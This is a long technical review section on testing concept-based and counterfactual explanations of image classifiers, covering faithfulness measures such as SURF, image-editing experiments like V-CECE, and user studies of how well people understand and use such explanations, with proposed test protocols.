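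## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

A method that retrieves a counterfactual picks an image the classifier has already put in the target class, so Dervakos and colleagues describe their explanations as guaranteed to be valid. The guarantee applies to the retrieved image as a whole, not to any single edit on the list.

Suppose the original photograph shows a man in a cap standing beside a bike in a shop, and the retrieved one shows a man in a helmet riding a bike on a road. The edits replace the cap with a helmet, "standing beside" with "riding", and the shop with a road. The model's output may depend on any of these, on a combination of them, or on the lighting, which neither description mentions.

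Dervakos and colleagues concede that they can't test the edits on the first photograph, but argue that the explanation still suggests what to test next, such as photographs of wild animals in bedrooms. On this view, a retrieved counterfactual is a hypothesis that someone must test before reporting it as the reason.

Dervakos and colleagues followed up one suspicious result, for a classifier that diagnoses COVID-19 from recordings of coughs. The edits from "negative" to "positive" often changed a man into a woman. In the classifier's training data, 42% of the women and 27% of the men had the disease, and they concluded that the classifier had wrongly linked sex to infection. The classifier could have learned this link from the training data, but the difference in infection rates doesn't prove that it did. If more women than men in the explanation dataset were infected, a classifier that responded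 only to signs of disease would produce the same edits. A better test would be to compare the COVID-19 classifier's outputs for men and women with the same infection status.

Tests of faithfulness either use a surrogate to predict the model's output from the concepts or change the image and run the model again.

### Predicting the output from the concepts

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate can use it to reproduce the model's output for every input. Otherwise, the error is the average distance between the surrogate's output and the model's. The result depends on the choice of surrogate and distance, and they found that nearly every new method came with its own choice. They propose a common measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF).

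SURF applies to methods such as CRAFT, which discover unnamed concepts inside a network. For each class, such a method produces a few concepts, usually directions in the network's last hidden layer, and an importance for each. SURF computes the score for class i as

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja keep the formula this simple because it stands for the calculation that readers have to do in their heads to get from the explanation to the output. The formula also has no parameters to fit, so fitting can't make up for a bad explanation.

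The network's own last layer has the same form. It computes a class score by multiplying the features h by a list of weights fᵢ and adding up the results, apart from a constant. This can be rewritten as

yᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖ × (h · fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖)

so a single concept per class, with the direction of the weights as the concept and their length as its importance, explains the last layer perfectly.

SURF measures the surrogate's error over all classes in two ways. One is the average absolute difference between the model's class scores and the surrogate's. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for "driver", 0.3 for "passenger" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", while the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The surrogate gets the top class right but the second class wrong, and its probability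 error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

### The random-concept check

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they could already rank by faithfulness. They took a network that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object and explained it first with the concepts and importances from its last layer, then with the same concepts but random importances, and finally with random concepts and random importances. They compared SURF with measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. The table gives the probability error.

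| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the last layer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure uses the concepts to rebuild the network's features, then runs the original last layer on the rebuilt features. It ignores the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an additional network with about a million parameters to rebuild the features, and random concepts scored far better than the correct ones.

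SURF passes the check, but this is a modest achievement. It gives zero in the first row because it has the same form as the last layer, and it barely separates correct concepts with random importances from a completely random explanation.

The check also exposes a weakness in a common measure of fidelity, the percentage of images for which the surrogate and the model have the same top class. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still matched the model's top class for 97.5% of images.

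### Which methods failed, and by how much

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. Rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of all 101 classes matches the model's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Probability error | Top class matched | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
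| Random explanation, for comparison | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

By probability error, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as a random explanation, and CDISCO did worse. The sparse autoencoder, which learns many concepts but allows only a few to be active at once, did best, but it still put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. It also did best on two other networks, with errors of 0.226 and 0.567.

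Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, though they set no cut-off for an acceptable error. This may be unfair to CRAFT, whose importances measure how much the output varies when a concept changes and were not designed as multipliers for a class score. Rescaling them might reduce the error, but scale can't be the whole problem, because CRAFT's rank correlation is close to zero and rank correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

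Another cause is that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "teapot" may describe teapots well and still give a meaningless teapot score to a photograph of a chair. This matters much more to a reader who wants to know why the model chose one class over another than to one who wants to know what the images it classifies as teapots have in common.

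With more concepts, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off.

### Applying the check to a named vocabulary

The same measures of error and the same random check work for a surrogate that uses named concepts, such as the formula that explained "bedroom" by beds and coffee tables. For the random check, the builder shuffles the labels among the photographs, refits the surrogate, and compares the two versions on photographs that neither fit used. If the version with real labels does no better than the one with shuffled labels, the explanation is worthless.

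The check doesn't remove proxy concepts. In the street example, the rule based on taxis reproduced 95% of the outputs and the rule based on skyscrapers reproduced 70%. After shuffling, either rule would match about 50% on average. Both rules pass easily, although the model doesn't respond to skyscrapers.

A low score also means something different when the concepts are named. SURF computes the amount of each concept from the network's own features, so a large error suggests a fault in the explanation. Labels for named concepts come from people or a scene graph generator, so the same error may come from wrong labels or a missing word. SURF doesn't test names, so someone could call a group of taxi crops "yellow" instead of "taxi" without changing the score.

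SURF also covers only the network's last layer. It leaves open how the network got from pixels to the features that its concepts describe.

### Changing the image and running the model again

Kumar and Ahuja reject tests that delete concepts because it is often unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others. They also object that the result may be unlike any real image, so the model's response may have little to do with its normal behaviour. They cite an attack in which researchers changed how a model treated unnatural inputs in order to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature.

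These are strong objections to painting a helmet grey. But if every rider in a collection wears a helmet and nobody else does, no surrogate fitted to that collection can separate the effect of riding from the effect of helmets. The objections are therefore a reason to make edits realistic and control for their side effects, not to rely on surrogates alone.

Dervakos and colleagues planned to use generative models to apply their edits, and a later project from the same university did so. In V-CECE, Spanos and colleagues test a counterfactual as follows:

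1. Retrieve the nearest image in the target class and compute the edits to its list of objects.
2. Choose the next edit. In the "local" version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model, looks at the image and picks the most sensible one. In the "global" version, the edits that matter most across the whole collection go first. A third version applies the edits for this image in the global order.
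3. Ask Claude where an added object should go, or what is likely to be behind a removed one.
4. Find and outline the region, and have an image generator, Stable Diffusion, repaint it.
5. Run the classifier. Stop if the output has changed to the target class, and otherwise return to step 2 until no edits are left.

In the main test, classifiers had to sort photographs taken from cars into "stop" and "move". Spanos and colleagues showed 31 people the sequences of edited images and asked at which step "stop" should become "move". The table gives the average number of edits for the images in this survey. The numbers for people vary because each classifier produced different sequences.

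| Classifier | Edits until the output changed | Edits until people would change it | Final images without obvious faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet (convolutional) | 5.22 | 2.21 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30% |
| Swin (transformer) | 6.31 | 2.25 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81% |
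| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70% |

In one photograph, a car blocks the way. Removing the car was enough to change the answers of people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but DenseNet's output changed only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. The explanation "stop, because a car is in the way" is therefore wrong or incomplete for DenseNet, even though it sounds sensible.

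### What the edit counts show

Spanos and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models share people's understanding of the scenes and that the other networks don't, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

Each additional edit does more damage to the image. If an output changes after six edits, the cause may be the sixth edit, the combination of edits, or the accumulated damage, and the experiment doesn't show which. The prompt also told the Claude models to decide from the car's surroundings whether it had to stop, whereas the other classifiers had to learn the distinction from labelled examples.

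Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the classifiers and also helped to choose and place the edits. This might have favoured it, but the choosing probably didn't, because across the full set of driving images it needed more edits when it chose their order (3.10) than with the global order (2.65).

The gap between model types also disappeared on photographs from Visual Genome. ResNet18, a convolutional network, needed 2.53 to 2.56 edits, depending on the version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.68 to 2.96. So the result for driving scenes may reflect those classifiers or that task more than a general difference between kinds of network. Spanos and colleagues call the human results early insights because the survey was small.

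The experiment is more convincing as evidence that retrieval alone doesn't show which edits are needed to change a model's output. On Visual Genome, the retrieved explanations listed about 12 or 13 edits, but the outputs changed after two or three. For bedrooms and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 121 different edits had non-zero importance after retrieval, but only 12 did after testing. Most of the listed edits were apparently unnecessary, though a different few might have been enough if the edits had been made in a different order.

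With DenseNet and driving scenes, 11% to 15% of the images never reached the target class, even after every edit, although Spanos and colleagues write that applying the full set of edits is guaranteed to change the class. Each of these edited images had the same list of objects as an image in the target class but got a different output. Either the generator drew the edits badly, or the classifier depends on something that the list doesn't contain.

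### Comparing what matters to people and to models

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, also removed objects, but to test whether the objects that matter most to people are the ones that matter most to vision-language models. They edited 307 photographs to make 1,306 versions, each missing one object or group of similar objects. They asked 227 people and 19 models to describe in one sentence what was happening. No person saw two versions of the same scene.

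A program turned each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The importance of an object o is

importance(o) = 1 − average similarity between descriptions with and without o

and the object with the highest importance is the critical one. Two groups of people agreed on the critical object in 73% of scenes. The models agreed with people in 57% to 65%.

The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on large, central and high-contrast objects, and less on whether a person was present. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions the most, from fishing equipment to a pile of trash. The rod was not critical for any of the 19 models, and a larger white bird had more effect on their descriptions.

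In the quarter of scenes where people agreed most, the models found the critical object 92% of the time, compared with 100% for people. In the quarter where people agreed least, models and people did not differ significantly.

These results concern descriptions, so they don't show which objects determine a class label. But they show why we can't test an explanation's faithfulness by people's sense of what matters in a picture. An explanation that names the fishing rod would seem right to most readers but be wrong about the models. Heatmaps were no substitute either, since for one model, three kinds of heatmap correlated negatively with the importance of objects measured by removing them.

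### Separating the edit from its side effects

When an image editor removes an object, it can also alter the rest of the image, which could itself change the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by running each image through the same editor with an instruction to preserve its content, then measuring how much the model's answer changes. Removing an object changed the answers more than this reconstruction did.

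The control matters because reconstruction alone can change the output almost as often as removing an object does. If removing helmets changes the output for 40 of 100 photographs, and reconstruction alone changes it for 30, the absence of helmets may account for only about ten of the changes.

The same researchers rejected an edit if more than 20% of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area belonged to the named object. Only 35.5% of the candidate images from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed all the checks. When they inspected 141 examples by hand, the edit and its description were correct in 88% of them. The checks improve the test but also skew it toward easy edits, such as removing a small object from a plain background rather than a bike from under its rider.

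Ding and colleagues accept an edit only if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside the target region and less than 30% of those outside it. The second limit is generous, since an edit can change more than a quarter of the background and still pass.

Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different type of image editor, and the gap between people and models remained. They also measured changes outside the removed object and found that these affected people and models similarly, with one exception among the 19 models. These results make artefacts an unlikely cause of the gap, though the edited images may still contain some.

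### Correlated objects and redundant evidence

An explanation can be true even if the model's output stays the same after an edit to the image. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If an edit removes the headlights, the tyres and windscreen are still enough to recognise the car, so the answer need not change. The new explanation may include the fact that the headlights are missing, but it must no longer include them as evidence.

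A builder has to change the correlated concepts both separately and together to distinguish redundant evidence from irrelevant evidence. The table shows four possible classifiers, each using a different rule to output "driver" (D) or "pedestrian" (P).

| Photograph | Riding | Helmet | Riding or helmet | Riding and helmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding with a helmet | D | D | D | D |
| Riding without a helmet | D | P | D | P |
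| Standing with a helmet | P | D | D | P |
| Standing without a helmet | P | P | P | P |

A collection that contains only the first and last kinds of photograph can't distinguish the four classifiers. Removing the helmet from a rider separates the classifiers that require a helmet from those that don't. The third row is still needed to tell "riding" from "riding or helmet", and "helmet" from "riding and helmet".

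A test should count changes in probability as well as changes in the predicted class. If removing the helmet lowers the probability of "driver" from 0.95 to 0.55, the helmet matters, even though the predicted class is still "driver".

### Relations that can't change alone

V-CECE edits only lists of objects, and the object-removal studies don't test relations either. In an image of a man riding a bike, removing the bike also removes the relation *riding*, so either could be responsible if the model's output changes. Changing *riding* to *standing beside* keeps both objects, but it also moves the man, straightens his legs and uncovers the bike's seat, and any of these could change the output.

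No single edit solves this, but several imperfect ones can help if their side effects differ. For the cyclist, a builder could use four versions of the same scene:

- the man riding
- the man standing beside the bike
- the man sitting on the parked bike with both feet on the ground
- the man riding, with a bag hiding his legs and the seat

If the classifier depends on riding, it should output "driver" for the first and last versions of the photograph, in which the man is riding the bike, and "pedestrian" for the other two. If it depends on his position above the bike, it will output "driver" for the third too. If it depends on visible legs or a covered seat, its output may change for the last version, although he is still riding. Staged photographs are better than generated ones for this test because an image editor has to redraw most of the man and the bike to change how they are related.

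### A test protocol

Suppose an explanation attributes the output "driver" to the triple (man, riding, bike). The explanation can be wrong because a label is wrong, because the vocabulary has no word for what the model responds to, or because the model depends on another concept even though the labels are correct and the vocabulary is adequate. The following steps distinguish these cases.

1. **Write down a prediction.** For example, "driver" should become "pedestrian" when the man stands beside the bike, and should stay the same when his helmet disappears. Decide in advance how large a change counts.
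2. **Check the labels.** Ask people whether the triples in the explanation, and those for its likely rivals, are true of each photograph. Correct them and compute the explanation again.
3. **Fit a surrogate to the corrected labels.** Test it on new photographs, and compare it with a surrogate fitted to shuffled labels. Look for photographs with the same description but different outputs.
4. **Change the named concept and run the model.** Also run it on a reconstruction with no intended change, and on an image with an irrelevant edit of about the same size.
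5. **Change the rivals.** Start with correlated concepts in the vocabulary, such as the helmet, alone and together with the named concept. Then try things that the vocabulary doesn't cover, such as motion blur.
6. **Check the images.** Ask people who don't know the model's outputs whether each edit worked and whether anything else changed. Discard the failures.

| What is wrong | After correcting the labels | Surrogate on new photographs | Changing the named concept | Changing the rivals |
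|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The explanation stays the same | Matches the model well | The output changes | No effect |
| A label | The explanation changes | Matches better than before | The output changes for the concept in the new explanation | No effect |
| A missing concept | The explanation stays the same | Usually matches poorly, and identical descriptions get different outputs | Little or no effect | The output changes with something outside the vocabulary |
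| The claim about the model | The explanation stays the same | Can match well | Little or no effect | The output changes with another concept in the vocabulary |

For example, suppose a builder tests 100 photographs of riders in helmets. Reconstruction changes the output for 5 of them, moving the rider to stand beside the bike changes it for 8, and removing the helmet changes it for 91. If the labels were right, the claim about riding is wrong, and the classifier depends on helmets.

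The surrogate alone can't always distinguish the last two rows of the table. If blur appears in nearly every photograph of someone riding, a surrogate based on *riding* will match a classifier that responds to blur. The builder can find the missing concept only by changing the blur. If no single edit changes the output, the builder should try combinations before concluding that the vocabulary is at fault. If reconstruction alone changes the output as often as the edits do, the test is inconclusive, and the builder needs a better image editor or staged photographs.

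The order of the steps matters because the errors can occur together. A missing helmet label makes the surrogate look worse, so a builder could look for new concepts when the vocabulary already has the right one.

The editing takes the most work. In the two datasets above, only 35% to 41% of the edits passed the quality checks. At that rate, a builder needs about 240 to 280 photographs to get 100 usable ones for a single edit, and more if each photograph needs several successful edits.

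## Testing whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be too long to read, or name things that people can't find in a photograph. To find out, researchers need to study people. They have used four kinds of measure:

| Measure | What people do | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Choose the explanation that they like better or find more accurate | The explanation appeals to people |
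| Recognition | Say which of the named concepts are in a photograph | People understand the names and can find the things |
| Output prediction | Say what the model will output for a new photograph | People can get from the explanation to the output |
| Task learning | Learn to sort photographs into the right classes | The explanation teaches the difference between the classes |

None of these tests measures faithfulness. As the first section explained, people who wrongly believe that a helmet-based classifier depends on *riding* can still predict most of its outputs. They can easily recognise riding, and may prefer this explanation because riding is what makes someone a driver. The false explanation will also teach them to tell drivers from pedestrians better than the true one would.

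Output prediction comes closest to measuring faithfulness, if the test includes some bareheaded riders. But people can score low even when the explanation is true, because they misread the photograph or lose track of a long list.

### Recognising concepts and predicting outputs

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured recognition, output prediction and preference in a study of 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most participants knew little about machine learning. One group of 25 saw explanations with 8 concepts, another 25 saw 16, and 50 saw 32. The remaining 25 saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each of the model's outputs.

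People in the concept groups looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see. The page then added up the weights of these concepts for each of four scene types, which were labeled with letters or numbers instead of names. People then chose the scene type they thought the model had predicted.

A single missed tick can change the answer. The photograph in the study's practice example shows a wall, a floor and a person. The last number in each sum is a constant.

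| Scene | Score with all three ticked | Score if the floor is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 + 1.63 + 1.25 + 0.02 = **6.44** | 4.81 |
| 2 | 2.43 + 0.42 = 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 3.07 − 2.24 + 1.37 + 2.02 = 4.22 | **6.46** |
| 4 | −1.81 − 1.66 + 1.38 + 0.00 = −2.09 | −0.43 |

The main results were:

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Outputs predicted | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
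| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The recognition score is the percentage of the concepts in a photograph that people ticked. It ignores false ticks, so someone who ticked every box would score 100%. The longer lists also contained concepts that are harder to spot than "sky" or "wall", such as "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name" in one list of 32. Some of the decline may therefore come from which concepts were listed rather than how many. Comparing recognition of the same eight concepts in a short list and a long one would separate the two effects.

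Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all the groups learned something. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example photographs. But individual scores varied widely, and with 25 people in each group, the difference of 4.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the study could have missed a substantial advantage for either kind of explanation.

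The two figures also measure slightly different things. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues report how often the model's output matched the scene that scored highest based on the concepts a person ticked. The people who saw example photographs had no scores and had to judge for themselves.

### How well the data support a limit of 32

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as an upper limit, beyond which explanations become much less useful, but their results don't show a turning point there. Nobody in the study used an explanation with more than 32 concepts. Recognition fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts and by only 4.2 points between 16 and 32, and output prediction hardly changed.

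People's stated preferences also support the limit. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants a chart of how often explanations of different sizes matched the model, and asked them to choose a size. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves 12% for four, the smallest option. So 73% of people chose 16 or fewer. The votes also depend on the chart. One participant, for example, chose 16 because larger explanations matched the model only slightly more often. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers looking for faults in a model may accept longer explanations than other users.

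The best evidence that 32 concepts is a lot may be that people in that group saw only five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set made the study too long and overwhelming.

However, the study's choice of photographs hid the main benefit of a longer list of concepts, which is that the explanation matches the model more often. The study used only photographs for which the explanation, applied to the correct labels, gave the model's output. Suppose that, across all photographs, an explanation with 8 concepts matches the model 60% of the time and one with 32 matches it 80% of the time. If people apply either one correctly 64% of the time, they will predict about 38% of the outputs with the short list and 51% with the long one, ignoring cases where a mistake happens to give the right prediction.

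So the data support keeping lists short, but they don't establish a particular limit. A builder could start with eight concepts and add more only if people then predict more outputs correctly on unfiltered photographs. UFO makes it easy to produce explanations of different lengths because the user sets the number of concepts.

### Choosing between retrieved birds

In the studies of counterfactual explanations for bird classifiers, people compared the images that different methods retrieved. Dervakos and colleagues showed 33 people a photograph of a bird and two counterfactual images, one from their own method and one from the region-swapping method in *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022). Participants chose which of the two birds was closer in meaning to the first, ignoring posture and background.

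Dimitriou and colleagues later ran a similar test of their graph method. Their 33 participants were unpaid software engineering students aged 19 to 25 who knew nothing about bird species.

| Study | Methods compared | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dervakos, ResNet-50 classifier | Concept sets and region swapping | 34.9% | 14.7% | 50.4% |
| Dervakos, VGG-16 classifier | Concept sets and region swapping | 23.7% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
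| Dimitriou | Graphs and concept sets | 48.9% | 19.3% | 31.8% |
| Dimitriou | Graphs and region swapping | 48.4% | 26.3% | 25.3% |

In the first study, people most often answered "can't tell" because the two images were often similar and sometimes identical. Dervakos and colleagues treat the result as a draw, which is still respectable for a method that doesn't look inside the classifier. But the study can't support their conclusion that users find the explanations understandable and satisfactory, because people compared only the images and weren't asked about the edits, the part of the explanation that gives a reason.

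The preference for graphs in the second study is clearer, and it fits the smaller number of edits that the graph method needed for these birds. Dimitriou and colleagues report that both results are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.00000009. These p-values and the percentages are consistent with a test that compared 88 judgements in the first comparison and 316 in the second with an even split between the three answers. Such a test would also give a low p-value if nearly everyone had answered "can't tell". In the first comparison, volunteers chose the graphs 43 times and the alternative 17 times, so the preference is probably real. But each volunteer could judge as many birds as they liked, so a few people may have supplied many of the answers.

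### Learning to tell two species apart

Dimitriou and colleagues also tested whether their explanations could teach people the difference between two species, which they called A and B. The test followed a procedure that Vandenhende and colleagues had used:

1. People saw unlabelled photographs of both species and could answer "I don't know".
2. They studied pairs of training examples, one from each species. Each pair came with two scene graphs, in which colours marked the concepts to add, replace or delete to turn A into B.
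3. They saw the photographs from the first step again and had to choose A or B.

Seventeen students saw photographs and graphs in the second step and then classified 93.88% of the test photographs correctly. Another 16 saw only the graphs and edits, and scored 89.28%. This second group had to learn from words alone which features to look for, and then find them on the birds in the test photographs. Guessing would give 50%, so these scores are good evidence that people can use a vocabulary of parts and colours.

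The graphs' effect on the first group is harder to judge, because that group also studied labelled photographs. People can learn to tell two birds apart from labelled photographs alone, and no group saw the photographs without the graphs.

Dimitriou and colleagues compare their results with 82.1% for region swapping, but this figure comes from the earlier study by Vandenhende and colleagues, which differed in several ways:

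- It used 25 paid workers from Mechanical Turk instead of student volunteers.
- It covered 155 pairs of species, and workers repeated the procedure with new pairs. Each student did it only once.
- The workers saw only the region that the first edit would change, with the rest of the bird blurred. The students saw the full list of edits.
- The 82.1% is for image pairs that Vandenhende and colleagues chose because their method did especially well at matching the same body part in both birds. With random pairs, the score was 80.5%.

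The choice of pairs made little difference to their own method's scores, but its rivals scored about 77% with random pairs and 63% to 64% with the chosen ones. Random pairs are fairer for comparing methods. Because of the other differences, a lead of seven to twelve points over region swapping doesn't show that people learn better from concepts than from image regions. Testing that would require a new experiment that randomly assigns similar people to the two methods and uses the same birds for both.

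Dimitriou and colleagues ran the test only on birds because people already know how to tell a bedroom from a kitchen. They imagine a collection in which the bedrooms have televisions and the kitchens don't. The explanation would then often be "add a TV", but people would ignore it and classify new photographs by common sense. Dimitriou and colleagues conclude that such an explanation would have no value to people.

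I draw the opposite conclusion. If the classifier depends on televisions, users could learn from this explanation that the classifier will misclassify a kitchen with a television. Task learning can't detect this benefit because it scores people against the correct class. Asking people what the classifier would output, instead of what the room is, would fix the problem.

### Explaining why a robot failed

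In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) gave people without technical training a more practical task: working out why a household robot had failed to pick up an object and how to help it.

They first compared giving people no explanation of each failure, a vague one, such as "the credit card is occluded", and one with a relation, such as "the credit card is underneath a newspaper". People found the explanation with a relation significantly more helpful for every type of failure.

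Das and Chernova wrote these relations by hand. They then trained a scene graph generator on simulated pictures of cluttered homes. Given the correct boxes and object names, it named 84.9% of the relations correctly. Each picture contained about 30 relations, and they found that listing every one that involved the credit card hid the cause of the failure. They therefore trained a second program to compare relations two at a time and pick the one that better described the cause. The final explanation contains only the highest-ranked relations.

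In a study with 90 people and four types of failure, explanations from scene graphs significantly improved people's ability to identify the failure and choose the right help, compared with vaguer explanations. This is more useful evidence than people's preferences because it measures whether they can act on an explanation, such as by lifting a newspaper when they read that an object is underneath it.

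It doesn't show that the relation alone made the difference, because the better explanation also mentions the newspaper. A version such as "there is a newspaper near the credit card" would test this. None of the studies in this section compares explanations that name the same objects with and without their relations.

The study also doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful to the robot's software. The program that ranks the relations was trained on examples that people had labelled using their knowledge of each failure. If the real cause were a fault in the gripper's software, the program could still pick the newspaper.

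### Comparing a program's concepts with people's

In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) asked whether a program can describe the difference between two sets of images as well as people can. They used *concept induction*, a search for descriptions that fit the images in one set but not those in the other. Their program took the object labels of ADE20k photographs, linked them to a hierarchy of about 1.9 million Wikipedia categories, and returned the seven categories that best separated the sets.

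The researchers compared these lists with two others. For the first, three people looked at the same images and wrote down concepts, which the researchers combined into a list of seven, starting with those all three mentioned. For the second, the researchers mixed the two sets of images before running the program, so the listed concepts appeared in the images but didn't separate the original sets.

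The analysis covered 296 people from Mechanical Turk and 45 pairs of image sets, such as bedrooms and parks. People saw two lists at a time and chose the one they thought was more accurate. They chose the human list over the program's 87% of the time, and the program's over the mixed one 87% of the time.

The averages don't show that people chose the mixed list more often than the program's for four of the 45 pairs. For valleys and yards, they did so 74 times out of 98. They chose the program's list more often than the human list for only one pair, poolrooms and driveways.

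Preference can't measure faithfulness, which is especially clear in this experiment because there was no classifier. The people who wrote the winning lists described the pictures without having to find out what a model would do with them. Widmer and colleagues also used people's ratings in a pilot study to choose how the program ranked its concepts, which made its lists more appealing but not more faithful to any model. A second experiment used a real classifier's mistakes, and people again preferred the human explanations.

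### Why the results differ

People in the robot study preferred more detail, while people in the scene study wanted fewer concepts. These results are compatible because "underneath a newspaper" is more detailed than "occluded" but is only one statement. People seem to want few reasons, each specific enough to use. This preference explains why Das and Chernova had to filter the relations.

The results for concepts look harder to reconcile because concepts barely beat example photographs in the scene study, yet students learned to identify birds well from graphs and edits alone. The gap remains after adjusting for guessing, which would give 25% in the scene task and 50% in the bird task. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the group with 8 concepts scored 53 and the bird students without training photographs scored 79.

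The tasks differed in what people already knew. Ten photographs of "Scene B" may be enough to show people that it is a kitchen, and they can then use what they know about kitchens. The concept groups saw only a letter and a list of weights. Someone who has never heard of an auklet lacks such knowledge, so being told to look at the beak may help more. The bird task was also simpler, because people had to find a few differences between two species instead of checking a list against four scenes. To separate the effects of prior knowledge and task simplicity, researchers could give one group in the bird task only example photographs.

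### A minimal user test

A builder can test one explanation with 20 photographs and three groups of people. Suppose the faithfulness tests have shown that a classifier outputs "driver" for anyone wearing a helmet.

1. **Choose the photographs.** Use ten ordinary ones, such as riders with helmets and bareheaded pedestrians, and ten unusual ones, such as bareheaded riders and people in helmets standing beside bikes. Run the classifier on all of them, and keep any for which the explanation gives the wrong output.
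2. **Assign people to groups at random.** The first group gets the explanation about helmets. The second gets ten example photographs for each output. The third gets a plausible explanation that failed the faithfulness tests, such as one about riding.
3. **Ask for the classifier's output.** Tell people that the classifier can be wrong, so that they don't simply give the correct class. After they have answered, ask the first and third groups whether the named concept is in the photograph. Record how long they take.
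4. **Score the ordinary and unusual photographs separately.** The first and third groups should do about equally well on the ordinary ones. On the unusual ones, people who believe the false explanation should get nearly everything wrong.
5. **Ask about preferences last.** They can help with wording and layout, but shouldn't decide which explanation to use.

If scores vary about as much between people as they did in the scene study, a study with 45 people per group would detect a 15-percentage-point difference about four times in five. Detecting a five-point difference as reliably would take nearly 400 people per group.

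For the first group, the builder should also compare three scores: the number of outputs predicted correctly by the explanation using the correct labels, by the explanation using the concepts people recognised, and by the people themselves. Suppose the averages are 18, 15 and 12 out of 20. Two of the errors come from the explanation itself, so the builder can reduce them only by improving it. Another three come from recognition, so the builder should try clearer names or add a picture of each concept. The last three come from people applying the explanation incorrectly, which is a reason to shorten or reword it.
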